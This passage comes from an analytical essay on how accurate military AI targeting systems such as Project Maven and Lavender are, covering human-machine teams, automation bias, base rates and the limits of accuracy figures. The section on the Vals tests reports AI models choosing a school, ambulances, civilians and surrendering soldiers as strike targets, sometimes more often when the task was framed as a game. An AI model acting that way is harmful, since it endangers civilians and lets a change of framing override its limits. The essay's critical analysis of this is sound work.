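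The Pentagon has released no findings of its own. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found no final accounting, although an American official told its reporters that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. In mid-July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had not yet ordered the standard intelligence review that would help explain the error. Yet in September, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the full report had been nearly complete for several months. Unless someone ordered the review soon after CNN's report, the investigators nearly finished without it, and their report may not explain why the record stayed wrong for so long.

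By October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to hold the report back until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. On 22 November, the Russian news site 72news.ru, citing an article in The Atlantic, wrote in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) that the causes of the strike had still not been given.

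## Do analysts working with the software do better than either alone?

Armed forces usually answer worries about recognition errors by saying that a person checks what the software finds. In most experiments, people with a good aid find more targets, and in one, strong observers using the software did slightly better than either the observers or the software alone. People can do worse with a poor aid than with none. An aid did not make twelve expert radar analysts in Israel any better at telling targets from other vehicles. They marked more of both kinds when they trusted the aid and fewer when they didn't.

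### Adding up two sets of mistakes

Suppose an analyst finds 84% of the tanks in a set of pictures and a program finds 60%, as in Bloomberg's comparison. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 6.4% of the tanks (0.16 × 0.40), so a team that reports a tank when either one finds it will find 93.6%. A team that reports a tank only when both find it will find 50.4% (0.84 × 0.60).

False alarms combine in the same way. The table assumes 100 tanks and 900 other vehicles, and that the analyst wrongly flags 5% of the others and the program 10%. (Both rates are invented.)

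| Who has to flag the vehicle | Tanks found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst | 84 | 45 | 65% |
| The software | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Either | 94 | about 130 | 42% |
| Both | 50 | about 5 | 92% |

Accepting every target that either the analyst or the software reports adds nearly ten tanks but almost triples the analyst's false alarms. Accepting only the targets that both report nearly eliminates false alarms but loses half the tanks.

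It is optimistic to assume that the analyst and the software miss tanks independently, because a tank under a tree is hard for both to find. If the software finds only tanks that the analyst also finds, accepting a detection from either gives 84%, the same as the analyst alone, and probably adds false alarms. Requiring both to agree then gives 60%. Most real pairs probably fall between independence and this complete overlap. In the Missouri search for missile sites, the students and the network missed different sites, which is encouraging.

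Few teams follow either rule strictly. Often the analyst looks only at the software's boxes and rejects the wrong ones, as the Missouri reviewers did. He then can't find more tanks than the software did, which is 60% here, or 57% if he wrongly rejects one real tank in 20. He would find 84% by himself. Checking only the boxes makes sense if the software misses very little, or if nobody has time to search the area by eye.

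The analyst would do better to search the whole picture first and then look at any boxes he hasn't marked. If he judges nine in ten of those correctly, he ends up with about 93 tanks and 54 false alarms, after about 95 extra looks. But this works only if he missed those tanks because he never looked at them. If he looked at a tank and took it for a lorry, a box around it may not change his mind.

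### How many false boxes people tolerate

The US military began testing target cueing, in which software marks places for an operator to check, long before modern neural networks. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reviews the early experiments. In a 1986 study by Jauer and others, operators looking for targets in radar images found 67% without help. With a cueing aid, they found 93% when it put no false boxes on the images and 90% when it put one on each. With three false boxes per image they found 67%, no better than without the aid.

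In Fulkerson's 1980 experiment, boxes always marked the real target, along with one, four or eight false ones. Participants did clearly better than without help only when there was one false box. They found more than four boxes distracting, but said that too few made them uneasy.

These limits are low compared with the ten false detections per square kilometre that *Point, click, destroy* reports for Maven. The radar images in See and colleagues' own experiment covered about 0.6 by 0.6 kilometres, so at Maven's rate each would have had nearly four false boxes. The comparison is rough because an operator can zoom in or hide some of the boxes.

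For that experiment, See and colleagues showed 12 volunteers 180 radar images twice, once with four boxes drawn on each image and once without. Every image contained a Scud missile launcher, a similar-looking lorry and a communications van. The volunteers had to point to the launcher. In a third of the images with boxes, all four boxes were on empty ground. None of the volunteers had used radar operationally, though nine had been in similar studies.

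On average, the boxes didn't change the volunteers' accuracy or speed, but they did make them more confident. The effect on performance depended on how many boxes were right. The volunteers did best when most of the boxes were on vehicles, and worse than with no boxes when all four were false. The extra confidence could mislead a commander, because an analyst might call a launcher "probable" without the software and "firm" with it, while being no more likely to be right.

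Aids that suggest a target's name have done better than aids that only draw a box around it. See and colleagues review several studies in which people identified ships in infrared images more accurately when a program suggested names. The program was right between 50 and 90% of the time, although in one study the 50% program made no significant difference. Adams found in 1991 that the benefit was greatest when the program was accurate and the image was badly distorted. Such aids may therefore also help in bad weather, if the program stays accurate.

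Using software did not reliably save time. In one study of ships, the best program made people only about 0.3 seconds faster. In a 1997 experiment by Entin and Entin, people found more targets with an aid but took about 25% longer to decide, possibly because they had to call up the program's reasons.

### Expert radar analysts

Most of those participants were not analysts. Setter, Marciano and colleagues tested 12 expert radar analysts from the Israeli Air Force in *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*, an undated paper from the University of Haifa. The researchers inserted 10 to 18 vehicles from the MSTAR collection into each background scene, arranged as an army might deploy them. The analysts marked the ones they thought were targets.

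In half of the test, red rectangles marked the choices of a simulated recognition program. The researchers set the program's precision at 80%, 50% or 33% and told the analysts which it was. For comparison, the analysts also saw mirror images of the same scenes without rectangles.

| Share of rectangles that were right | Targets found, without and with aid | Other vehicles wrongly marked, without and with aid |
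|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57.6% → 71.0% | 17.7% → 27.3% |
| 50% | 69.1% → 68.6% | 23.6% → 23.3% |
| 33% | 65.9% → 52.4% | 25.8% → 20.8% |

With the best aid, the share of targets the analysts found rose by 13 percentage points, but the share of other vehicles they wrongly marked as targets also rose, by ten points. With the worst aid, both shares fell. Calculated from these averages, d′ (a measure of how well someone tells two things apart) rises from 1.1 to 1.2 with the best aid and falls from 1.1 to 0.9 with the worst. In their own analysis, the researchers found no significant effect of the program's precision on d′.

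So the aid mostly lowered the analysts' thresholds for reporting a target. That can be useful when a miss has serious consequences, but telling analysts to be less cautious could have the same effect without software.

Setter and colleagues suggest a way to get a real improvement. If the program gave a separate confidence for each vehicle, analysts could lower their threshold only for the vehicles with the highest confidence, which should raise hits without raising false alarms as much. This works only if confidence is higher for real targets, and a program as overconfident as the Air Force's in 2021 could lead analysts to accept more wrong answers.

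Without the aid, experts found between 58 and 69% of the targets, which gives a human baseline for radar. Programs score about 99% on vehicles from the same collection, but their task is easier because each vehicle is centred in its own picture and they have trained on nearly identical pictures.

In *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids* (2008), the same group tracked the eyes of nine expert analysts working with a program that found 80% of the targets and was right about 80% of the time. The researchers told the analysts to examine every vehicle, marked or not, but they looked at marked vehicles more, never examined about 6% of the vehicles, and went back to some they had already rejected. The study didn't test the analysts without markings, so the program may not have caused them to skip vehicles. Still, analysts can't catch targets the software missed if they skip the unmarked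 vehicles.

The Haifa group's suggested remedy is to let analysts mark rejected vehicles in another colour so they can see which ones are left. A window with reference pictures of each vehicle didn't improve anyone's accuracy and seemed to slow people down.

### Strong and weak observers

In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, Deza, Surana and Eckstein (2019) used a neural network of the same design as one of GATR's. They had 120 people search computer-generated outdoor scenes for anyone carrying a weapon. Each scene had 20 people, zero to three of them armed. The network drew red boxes around people it classified as armed and blue boxes around the others. The researchers had stopped its training early, partly so that some observers would be better than it and some worse.

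Each observer did two 20-minute sessions, with the network's help in both, one or neither, so the researchers could separate the effect of that help from the effect of practice. They grouped observers by whether, in their first session, they had found more or fewer of the armed people than the network. The table gives d′ for the scenes where the people were smallest.

| | Alone | With the network |
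|---|---|---|
| Stronger observers | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| Weaker observers | 2.42 | 2.62 |
| The network | 2.78 | |

The stronger observers did better with the network than either they or the network did alone. The weaker ones also improved with it, but stayed below the network's score of 2.78, so they would have done better to copy its answers. That result is partly due to how the researchers formed the groups, since they put people in the weaker group for finding less than the network did.

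The gains in d′ are also less certain than they appear in the table. Deza and colleagues found no significant difference in d′ between the second sessions of people with and without the network. The evidence is stronger that both groups raised fewer false alarms with the network. When it was available, the weaker group averaged nine seconds on each picture, compared with 14 for the stronger group, so they may have relied on it for part of the search.

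An army would have to know which of its analysts are better than the software before choosing who makes the final decision, and that could change with every software update. The network in this test also had an easier task than Maven's, because it never drew a box on empty ground and its only mistakes were about whether a person was armed.

### Two analysts instead of seven

In the 1990s, engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed SAIP, a system that searched radar images and passed likely targets to analysts. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) reports that seven analysts and a supervisor typically needed about 30 minutes to produce a target report. With SAIP, two analysts and a supervisor could produce one within five minutes, which reduced the total labour from about 240 minutes to 15 or less.

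Novak and colleagues report accuracy only for the software alone. It gave the right answer for 45% of the vehicles in images with a resolution of one metre, and for 73% after the images were sharpened by computer. It was also supposed to answer "unknown" for two American vehicles that were not in its library, a lorry and the Humvee, but even after sharpening it labelled them as other military vehicles in 176 of 499 pictures. The analysts had to catch such mistakes using the sharpened image and the reference pictures that matched it best.

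Analysts would have had little time to check the software's results. *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation* (Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues, 1998) describes a system designed for a drone whose radar covered 2.3 square kilometres a second. A new scene would arrive about every minute, so each of two analysts would have two minutes per scene. The first stage of the software raised an average of 170 false alarms per square kilometre, and a later stage was supposed to remove up to 99% of them. If it removed 99%, about 235 would be left in each scene, giving the analyst about half a second for each. The software's last stages probably removed more, and it showed the most important scenes first.

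Sisterson and colleagues' design protected against the software's misses by requiring an analyst to look at all the incoming imagery, at least at low resolution, not only the places the software had marked. They reasoned that programs can go through huge amounts of imagery but are poor at using context, while people are good at using context but can't keep up with the volume for long.

Two military exercises in 1997 tested whether SAIP worked at all. It ran reliably through nearly 24 hours of radar collection over New Mexico, and the analysts "seemed pleased" with it. The exercises don't show whether two analysts with SAIP made more or fewer mistakes than seven without it.

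### Trusting the software too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without adequate checking. People who have seen a machine fail may instead ignore it even when it is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

An experiment can separate automation bias from aversion by asking for an answer before giving advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants classify ten aircraft as friendly or enemy. After each answer, they get a recommendation and can change their answer. Someone who drops a right answer because of wrong advice shows automation bias, and someone who keeps a wrong answer despite right advice may be showing aversion. The advice comes from either an "AI" or a "human analyst", so the researchers can also test whether people treat a machine differently from a colleague. They compare the general public with members of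 the US Military Academy, who are more like the people who would use such a system.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the same kind of test with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among the people who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore increase over-reliance if it takes people from knowing nothing to knowing a little.

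In both experiments, some participants read that the adviser was well tested and others that it was still in training, but this description did not affect whether the advice was right. If the researchers used all the conditions equally often, half the advice was wrong even from the "well tested" adviser. Better-tested software would presumably be right more often in practice, so these experiments show how much a description sways people, not how well a real team would do.

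### Somalia

Maven's analysts in Somalia initially found the software distracting because its flickering boxes marked nearly everything, and they very quickly stopped using it. Manson told Hendrix that the team had chosen Somalia partly because a failure there would attract little attention and partly because one of its members knew a commander there.

The team then sent someone who understood drone video to work alongside the analysts, in effect as free labour. He encouraged them to try again and to adjust how the software displayed what it found. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a filled blob. A blob could hide something on the person's shoulder, and the analysts needed to see whether it was a weapon.

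Eventually, during a live operation, the software marked someone hiding in the bushes whom no human had noticed. Some of the doubters then began to change their minds. Even the person promoting Maven there had thought it would never work. Manson says the software still remained "extremely shonky for years".

Finds like that make a combined team better than an analyst alone, but this is only one, and it doesn't show how many false boxes the analysts had to look at for each person the software found first. The analysts may have been right to switch the software off at the start. More than half of its detections were false even after it had improved, and in the cueing experiments that many false boxes could cancel the benefit. Keeping it off became a mistake only once it was good enough to help, and analysts who have stopped looking at a program can't easily tell when that happens.

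### Checking 5,000 targets a day

With large language models, Maven's reported capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came around to it. He then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea of why the system had selected them.

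No public account gives the number of people who check these targets or how long they take. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or 21 people working one eight-hour shift each. If the same 21 people checked 5,000 targets in that shift, they would have two minutes for each. The Missouri reviewers needed about a second to dismiss a patch of ground with no missile site on it, but finding out whether a building is still a barracks takes much longer.

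If the checks get worse as they get shorter, mistakes grow faster than the number of targets. Suppose that one proposed target in 20 is wrong, and that a ten-minute check catches 80% of the wrong ones but a two-minute check catches only 40%. With 1,000 targets, ten of the 50 wrong ones get through. With 5,000, it is 150 out of 250. (All three rates are invented.)

The 5,000 figure is the system's capacity, and actual strikes have been far fewer. By early April, about 40 days into the war with Iran, the United States had hit roughly 12,000 targets, according to Manson. At that average of 300 a day, the same 21 people could spend more than half an hour on each target. Time is shortest on days like the first, which had more than 1,000 targets, and for targets that may soon move.

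If 95 of every 100 suggestions are right, a perfectly careful person will also press "accept" 95 times, so the targeter's clicking isn't proof of automation bias either. It is more worrying that he couldn't see why the machine made its suggestions, which left him little to check them against.

The military replies that commanders always make the final decision. Manson agrees that they still decide whether to hit a target and bear the responsibility. But when she studied the system in 2023 and 2024, people had a part at six points in the decision process, and computers were replacing them at three and leaving them only a supervisory role at one. She also told Hendrix that Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not a human in the loop. She takes this to mean something more like supervision.

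The commander's decision is a safeguard against unlawful or unwise strikes, but a much weaker one against a wrong label if the commander sees only the same evidence as the targeter. Witnesses told Congress at a hearing in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

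The military could measure how good its checks are by adding known false targets to the queue during exercises and counting how many of them people accept. Airports do something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. If targeters rejected nearly all the false targets even when reviewing 5,000 targets a day, the reply about human control would be much more convincing.

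## What can a single accuracy figure tell someone deciding on a strike?

A commander deciding on a strike needs to know how likely it is that the object on the screen is a real target. An accuracy figure from one test can't give that likelihood by itself, because it also depends on how common such targets are in the area, how readily the software flags objects, and the weather. Even when software gets 95% of its answers right, the chance that the object is a real target can easily be one in seven. If the software has identified the object correctly, the commander still has to establish that the law allows an attack on it.

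### A hundred launchers among 10,000 vehicles

Suppose a force is looking for missile launchers in an area with 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are launchers. Its software finds 84% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles. The 84% is the soldiers' score in Bloomberg's comparison, and the other numbers are invented. The software flags 84 launchers and 495 other vehicles, so only 84 of its 579 flags are right, a precision of 14.5%.

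The software's overall accuracy still looks excellent at 94.9%, or 9,489 right answers out of 10,000, but 9,405 of those were other vehicles that it correctly left alone. Software that never flagged anything would score 99%, because it would be right about every vehicle that wasn't a target.

If half the vehicles were launchers, the same software would flag 4,200 launchers and 250 other vehicles, for a precision of 94.4%. Overall accuracy would fall to 89.5%, because the software is better at ruling out other vehicles than at finding launchers. Precision, which is what matters for a strike, can therefore rise by 80 points while the advertised accuracy drops by five.

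There is a quick way to work out precision for any area. Start with the odds that a vehicle is a launcher before the software has looked at it, then multiply:

odds after a flag = odds before × (recall / false alarm rate).

Here the multiplier is 0.84/0.05, or 16.8. The table shows what it does at different base rates.

| Share of vehicles that are launchers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
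| 1 in 2 | 94.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 65.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 14.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% |

Better recall would hardly help, because even if the software found all 100 launchers, its precision would rise only to 17%. To get 90% of its flags right, it would have to cut false alarms from 495 to about nine, a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

Checking with a different sensor helps much more. If the second sensor is as good as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, a second flag multiplies the odds by 16.8 again, and the chance of a real launcher rises from 14.5% to 74%. Running the same software on the same picture again adds no information.

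Knowledge of the area also helps in judging whether a flagged object is a launcher. A flag at a depot that a missile brigade uses deserves more trust than one on a motorway, because launchers are more common at the depot.

### Moving the threshold

The user can change all these figures by moving the threshold. The table shows estimated results for the same software and the same 10,000 vehicles, using the two-bell-curve model behind d′.

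| False alarm rate | Launchers found, of 100 | False flags | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33 | 10 | 77% | 99.2% |
| 1% | 62 | 99 | 39% | 98.6% |
| 5% | 84 | 495 | 14.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 96 | 1,980 | 5% | 80.2% |

The setting with the best overall accuracy misses two out of three launchers. Each additional launcher found also brings more false flags than the one before. Moving from the first row to the second adds about three false flags per launcher gained, the next step adds 18, and the last adds about 120.

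A manufacturer could truthfully say that this software can find 96% of launchers and that it can keep its false alarm rate to 0.1%, but these figures would be useless to a buyer because no single setting achieves both. The model's estimates are also least reliable at very strict thresholds, so a tester should measure performance at the setting the user intends to use.

### Averages over good and bad weather

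Suppose a program correctly identifies 70% of pictures taken in clear weather and 30% of those taken in snow. Its overall accuracy will be 66% if one test picture in ten is snowy, and 46% if six in ten are. Neither average is its accuracy on a given day, because that day is either clear or snowy.

The worse program can even have the higher average. Suppose a second program is right 75% of the time in clear weather and 35% of the time in snow, better than the first program in both. If half of its test pictures are snowy, it scores 55%, below the first program's 66% on the easier set.

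The 60% that Bloomberg reported for Maven could be an average of this kind. If a quarter of the pictures were snowy and the software got 30% of those right, it must have got 70% of the rest right. But nobody has published what share of the pictures were snowy, or even whether the 60% included them.

Similarly, an average can hide poor accuracy on rare vehicles. If nine in ten test vehicles are lorries, which the program names correctly 95% of the time, and the rest are launchers, which it names correctly 40% of the time, the average is 89.5%, but the 40% figure is more useful to a commander looking for launchers.

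Reporting accuracy separately for each condition and type of target lets users apply the figures that fit their case. The drawback is that each figure then comes from fewer pictures.

### How far to trust a small test

If software names 30 of 50 tanks correctly, its score is 60%. Its true rate could be somewhat higher or lower, since another 50 pictures of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. This uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95% range, calculated by a method that includes the true rate in about 95 tests out of 100. The range is about 46 to 72% for 30 out of 50, and about 71 to 92% for a group of soldiers who name 42 out of 50, or 84%.

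The soldiers are very probably more accurate, even though the two ranges just overlap. For them to be no better, both figures would have to be off in opposite directions at once, which is unlikely. The range for the difference is about 6 to 40 points, so the size of their lead is uncertain. With 500 pictures each, the ranges would shrink to about 56–64% and 81–87%. Bloomberg's 60% and 84% could have come from a test of either size.

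A perfect score needs the same caution. If software raises no false alarms on 300 vehicles that aren't targets, its true false alarm rate could still be about 1%, because software with that rate would make no mistakes on 300 vehicles about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of trials. Among the 9,900 other vehicles in the launcher example, a 1% rate means 99 false flags, more than the 84 correct ones. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a false alarm.

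A recent experiment with commercial AI models produced a real zero of this kind. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Vals, an independent evaluator in San Francisco, asked each model 32 times to pick out military objectives in satellite images of an area that included the school in Minab. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 selected the school 22 times, and OpenAI's models never did. By the rule of three, an OpenAI model that didn't select the school in any of its 32 runs could still select it in up to about 9% of runs.

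That limit also applies only when the wording is the same. When the researchers told the models that it was a game, three OpenAI models selected the school 9, 11 and 13 times. All the runs concerned one school, so even 3,000 of them would not show how the models treat other schools.

Three hundred video frames of one parked lorry are also closer to one trial than to 300, because if the software gets the first frame right, it will probably get most of the others right too. The number of different vehicles and places matters more than the number of pictures.

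### What each mistake costs

Overall accuracy and F1 weight a miss and a false alarm equally, but their consequences are very different. A missed launcher may fire at a city. Mistaking a bush for a launcher wastes a few seconds of an analyst's time, but mistaking a bus for one may lead to a strike that kills everyone on board.

Whoever sets the threshold can take this into account. If acting on a false target costs F and passing up a real one costs M, then acting has the lower expected cost when the probability that the target is real is above

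F / (F + M).

If a commander considers a strike on a civilian lorry 20 times as bad as letting a launcher escape, he should not strike unless the probability that the target is a launcher is above 20/21, or about 95%. For an analyst deciding whether to take a closer look, a false target takes only a minute to check. If finding a launcher is worth 500 minutes of work, the analyst should look at everything with a probability above 1/501, or about 0.2%.

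Each of the 579 flags in the launcher example has a 14.5% chance of being right. That is far too low to justify a strike, so acting on the flags without checking them would be dangerous. They are still very useful to an analyst, who could check them all in less than ten hours at one minute each.

The values of F and M are policy judgments that no test can supply, and reasonable people will disagree about them. The law also restricts the choice. Human Rights Watch (2024) points out that the laws of war presume people to be civilians, so a commander can't justify attacking someone of doubtful status simply by putting a high enough value on a possible fighter.

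False alarms also differ in kind, and a test can at least count each kind separately. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, does this for large language models that choose targets in a simulated conflict. He reports separate rates for civilian targets and for dual-use targets, such as bridges that serve both civilians and armed forces. He also reports the average and the maximum civilian harm that a model accepts. The maximum matters because nine strikes with no expected civilian deaths and one with 50 average only five.

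### The right name and the right to attack

Recognition software identifies an object by its appearance, but whether an attack is lawful depends on what the object is being used for at that moment and who is in or near it. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* sets out the principle of distinction, under which armed forces may attack only military targets and must spare civilians and civilian objects.

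Appearance is often a good guide to whether a target is lawful, since most tanks in a war are military targets. It is a poor guide for buildings, because a barracks and a school can look much the same from above. It can also mislead for soldiers, because a program can correctly label someone "soldier" when he is surrendering and the law forbids attacking him.

Several of the models that Vals tested selected ambulances, civilians and surrendering soldiers as military targets, NDTV reports. In one series of nearly 400 simulations, meant to resemble Ukraine, the models searched drone images for military targets. Some refused to select civilian objects but often selected them when told it was a game. In another series, many continued to select civilians after the images showed that strikes had wounded or killed them. A detector's precision for "person" could be 100% in both series, because it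 measures only whether the things labelled as people are people, not whether they are military targets.

The results don't show how a military system would perform. The Vals researchers called their test a simplified experiment, without the legal checks and human oversight of a real operation. They also had no access to the model versions made for governments. Anthropic said the evaluation assessed its model's image recognition, not its competence in any real military operation.

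Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* explains that those planning an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. A detector's accuracy is relevant to the second judgment only if someone also uses the detector to count the civilians nearby.

Israeli officers reportedly estimated how many people were in a building in Gaza by using phone signals to work out what share of the neighbourhood's residents had left. They then assumed the same share had left each building. If half had left the neighbourhood, a building that normally housed ten people would count as having five.

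Suppose each building houses one family of ten, and families leave or stay together. An estimate of five people per building may give about the right total for 100 buildings, 500 people. But it is wrong for every individual building, because each contains either ten people or none. Using an average accuracy to judge one flagged vehicle is the same mistake as using this estimate for one building.

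Just Security considers the practice unlawful, mainly because Israeli drones could have checked a building within minutes. The army might answer that early in the war it had no feasible way to get better information, and that a rough estimate was better than none. Just Security accepts that this may be true of some strikes, perhaps many, but does not accept it as a general permission to skip the check.

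### Lavender's 90%

The best-known accuracy figure from the war in Gaza is the 90% reported for Lavender, an Israeli program that rated people. Lavender worked mostly from surveillance data such as phone contacts, so this figure can't be compared with results for images. But this is a rare case in which outsiders know roughly how testers arrived at a figure and have reports of how an army used it.

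The figure comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) drew on the same interviews, so it isn't independent confirmation. The officers said the Lavender system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

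About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. They found the system was right about Hamas affiliation in 90% of cases, and the army then approved its sweeping use.

The 90% is a precision, which makes it more useful than most of the figures reported for Maven because it already reflects the base rate. At its peak the list had 37,000 names, and if 10% were wrong, that was 3,700 people. If Lavender rated all 2.3 million residents, the same 3,700 mistakes would be a false alarm rate of 0.16%, and a supporter could have said that it correctly cleared 99.8% of civilians. Checking only people on the list can't show how many militants Lavender missed.

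The sample was large enough that sampling error was a minor problem. If it contained 300 people and 270 were correct, the 95% range for accuracy is 86 to 93%. A list of 37,000 would then contain between about 2,600 and 5,100 wrong names.

The definition of a correct answer is a bigger problem. One source told +972 Magazine that the team training Lavender used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. The report doesn't give the definition used by the people who checked the sample. If it was equally loose, they would have counted a civil defence worker on the list as a correct result. Affiliation with Hamas also covers more people than membership of its military wing.

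The threshold changed too. A senior officer said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sample came from a list of 20,000 people, 90% of them militants, and that a lower threshold then added 17,000 people, half of them militants. The 90% figure would apply only to the original list. Precision would be 72% for the expanded list and 50% for the people added.

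The 90% figure can be roughly checked against prewar American and Israeli estimates, reported by The Guardian, that Hamas's military wing had 25,000 to 30,000 members. If 90% of the 37,000 names were right, the list contained 33,300 militants, more than the whole estimated membership. That doesn't disprove the 90%, because the list also covered Islamic Jihad and the estimates may have been too low. But the excess could also be explained by a loose definition of a militant, or by a sample taken when the list was shorter.

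The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this account. The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and said that analysts must independently verify each target. Its reply gave no accuracy figure.

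The officers described a much weaker check in practice. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, checking only that the target was a man. Such a check can remove women from the list but can't catch a man the system has mistaken for a militant.

Some other evidence is hard to reconcile with the army's denial. In a 2023 presentation, the head of data science at the intelligence unit that developed Lavender described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology, though it could not document when or where the army used it. An account in the NZ Herald says Lavender gives a percentage score for how likely someone is to belong to a militant group. But RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the army's systems.

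Even a reliable 90% would not be the success rate of the strikes. To hit the right person at home, the army also had to link the right phone to him and know that he was there. If each of these three steps is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right 73% of the time. The officers also said that the army at times allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. Suppose that 100 strikes each kill the intended person and three civilians, and ten of the intended people are not militants either. Then 90 of the 400 dead are militants, or 22.5%. (The rates and deaths in these two examples are invented.)

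### The case for a simple figure

One of the officers who used Lavender defended its statistical approach, telling +972 Magazine that he trusted it much more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". His argument is serious, because people make mistakes too, and armies rarely publish error rates for targets that analysts nominate without software. A system measured at 90% accuracy could well be more accurate than someone who is exhausted or angry. To find out, the army would have had to check a random sample of analysts' nominations in the same way.

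Statistical estimates can also be more accurate than expert judgment on questions about totals. During the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used the serial numbers of captured and damaged German tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. Conventional intelligence had put the figure at 1,400, and German records later showed 245, according to Just Security. The estimate was very useful for planning a campaign, but it could not help anyone decide whether a particular object was a tank.

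A single figure is also enough for some decisions. A developer who runs two versions of a program on the same pictures at the same false alarm rate can choose the one that finds more targets. A low score can also rule software out. If a program finds 30% of tanks in snow, that figure is enough to know that tanks may be present even when the program detects none.

How much more testing is needed depends on the use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, lists urgency and risk among the factors, and expects users to judge a system against how well they did without AI. By that standard, a modest test is enough for a program that puts pictures in order for analysts, because a mistake wastes only a little of their time, but a program whose flags may lead to a strike needs a much more demanding one.

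### What a usable report contains

The National Academies study distinguishes between testing an AI component, such as a target detector, and testing a system in which people and software work together. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argue that tests for targeting should cover the whole system of model, data, screens, operators, command structure and pace of work. A model that does well on a fixed set of pictures may do much worse when people have seconds to check each of thousands of results.

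Someone deciding on a strike would therefore need a report that states:

- the exact task, the possible answers and the rule for a correct one
- the sensor, the software version and the threshold
- the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms, with 95% ranges
- the number of different vehicles and places, as well as pictures
- separate results for each kind of weather, terrain and target
- the base rate in the test and the one expected in use
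- who made the ground truth, and how many of its labels are probably wrong
- whether stated confidence matched actual success in places the software had not trained on
- how people did on the same pictures in a stated time
- which mistakes involved civilians or protected objects
- how many false flags the operators caught at the pace of a real operation
- which conditions nobody tested.

Time saved is a separate measure from accuracy. The Pentagon says that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise, but Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified the claim.

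A commander with minutes to decide can't read all this, but the staff can prepare a short version in advance. For the launchers it might read: "In clear weather, at the current threshold, the software found 84 of 100 launchers (95% range 76 to 90%) and wrongly flagged 495 of 9,900 other vehicles. Where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, about one flag in seven is right. The software has not been tested in snow. A flag does not show who is in the vehicle or near it."

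## Do records of actual strikes show whether machine recognition reduces errors?

Public records don't show whether machine recognition reduces errors. The most detailed study, a November 2026 analysis of US strikes in Somalia, found that civilian deaths more than tripled after Project Maven arrived, and found no evidence that the software had reduced harm. But the United States had loosened its rules for strikes a few months earlier, the number of strikes more than doubled, and the military doesn't disclose which strikes used the software.

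A strike record measures something different from an image test. A tester counts right and wrong names. A strike record counts dead and injured people after intelligence has pointed to a target, a commander has judged it hostile, the rules of engagement have allowed an attack, and a weapon has hit a place where other people may be standing. Someone then has to report the dead. Roughly,

reported deaths = strikes × share that harm civilians × deaths in each of those × share of deaths reported.

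Recognition mainly affects the second factor, and only partly. A large bomb can kill the family next door even when the software has labelled the target correctly. If the software mistakes a rock for a lorry and a missile hits the rock, the error doesn't appear in the casualty count.

### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before Maven reached Baledogle air base in Somalia, in December 2017, with the two years after. Shabibi wrote the analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from military strikes, and the news outlet The Intercept co-published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The arrival date comes from Manson's reporting and the casualty figures from Airwars' own records. The first three rows of the table follow Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data*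 (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, and the last row is calculated from the first two.

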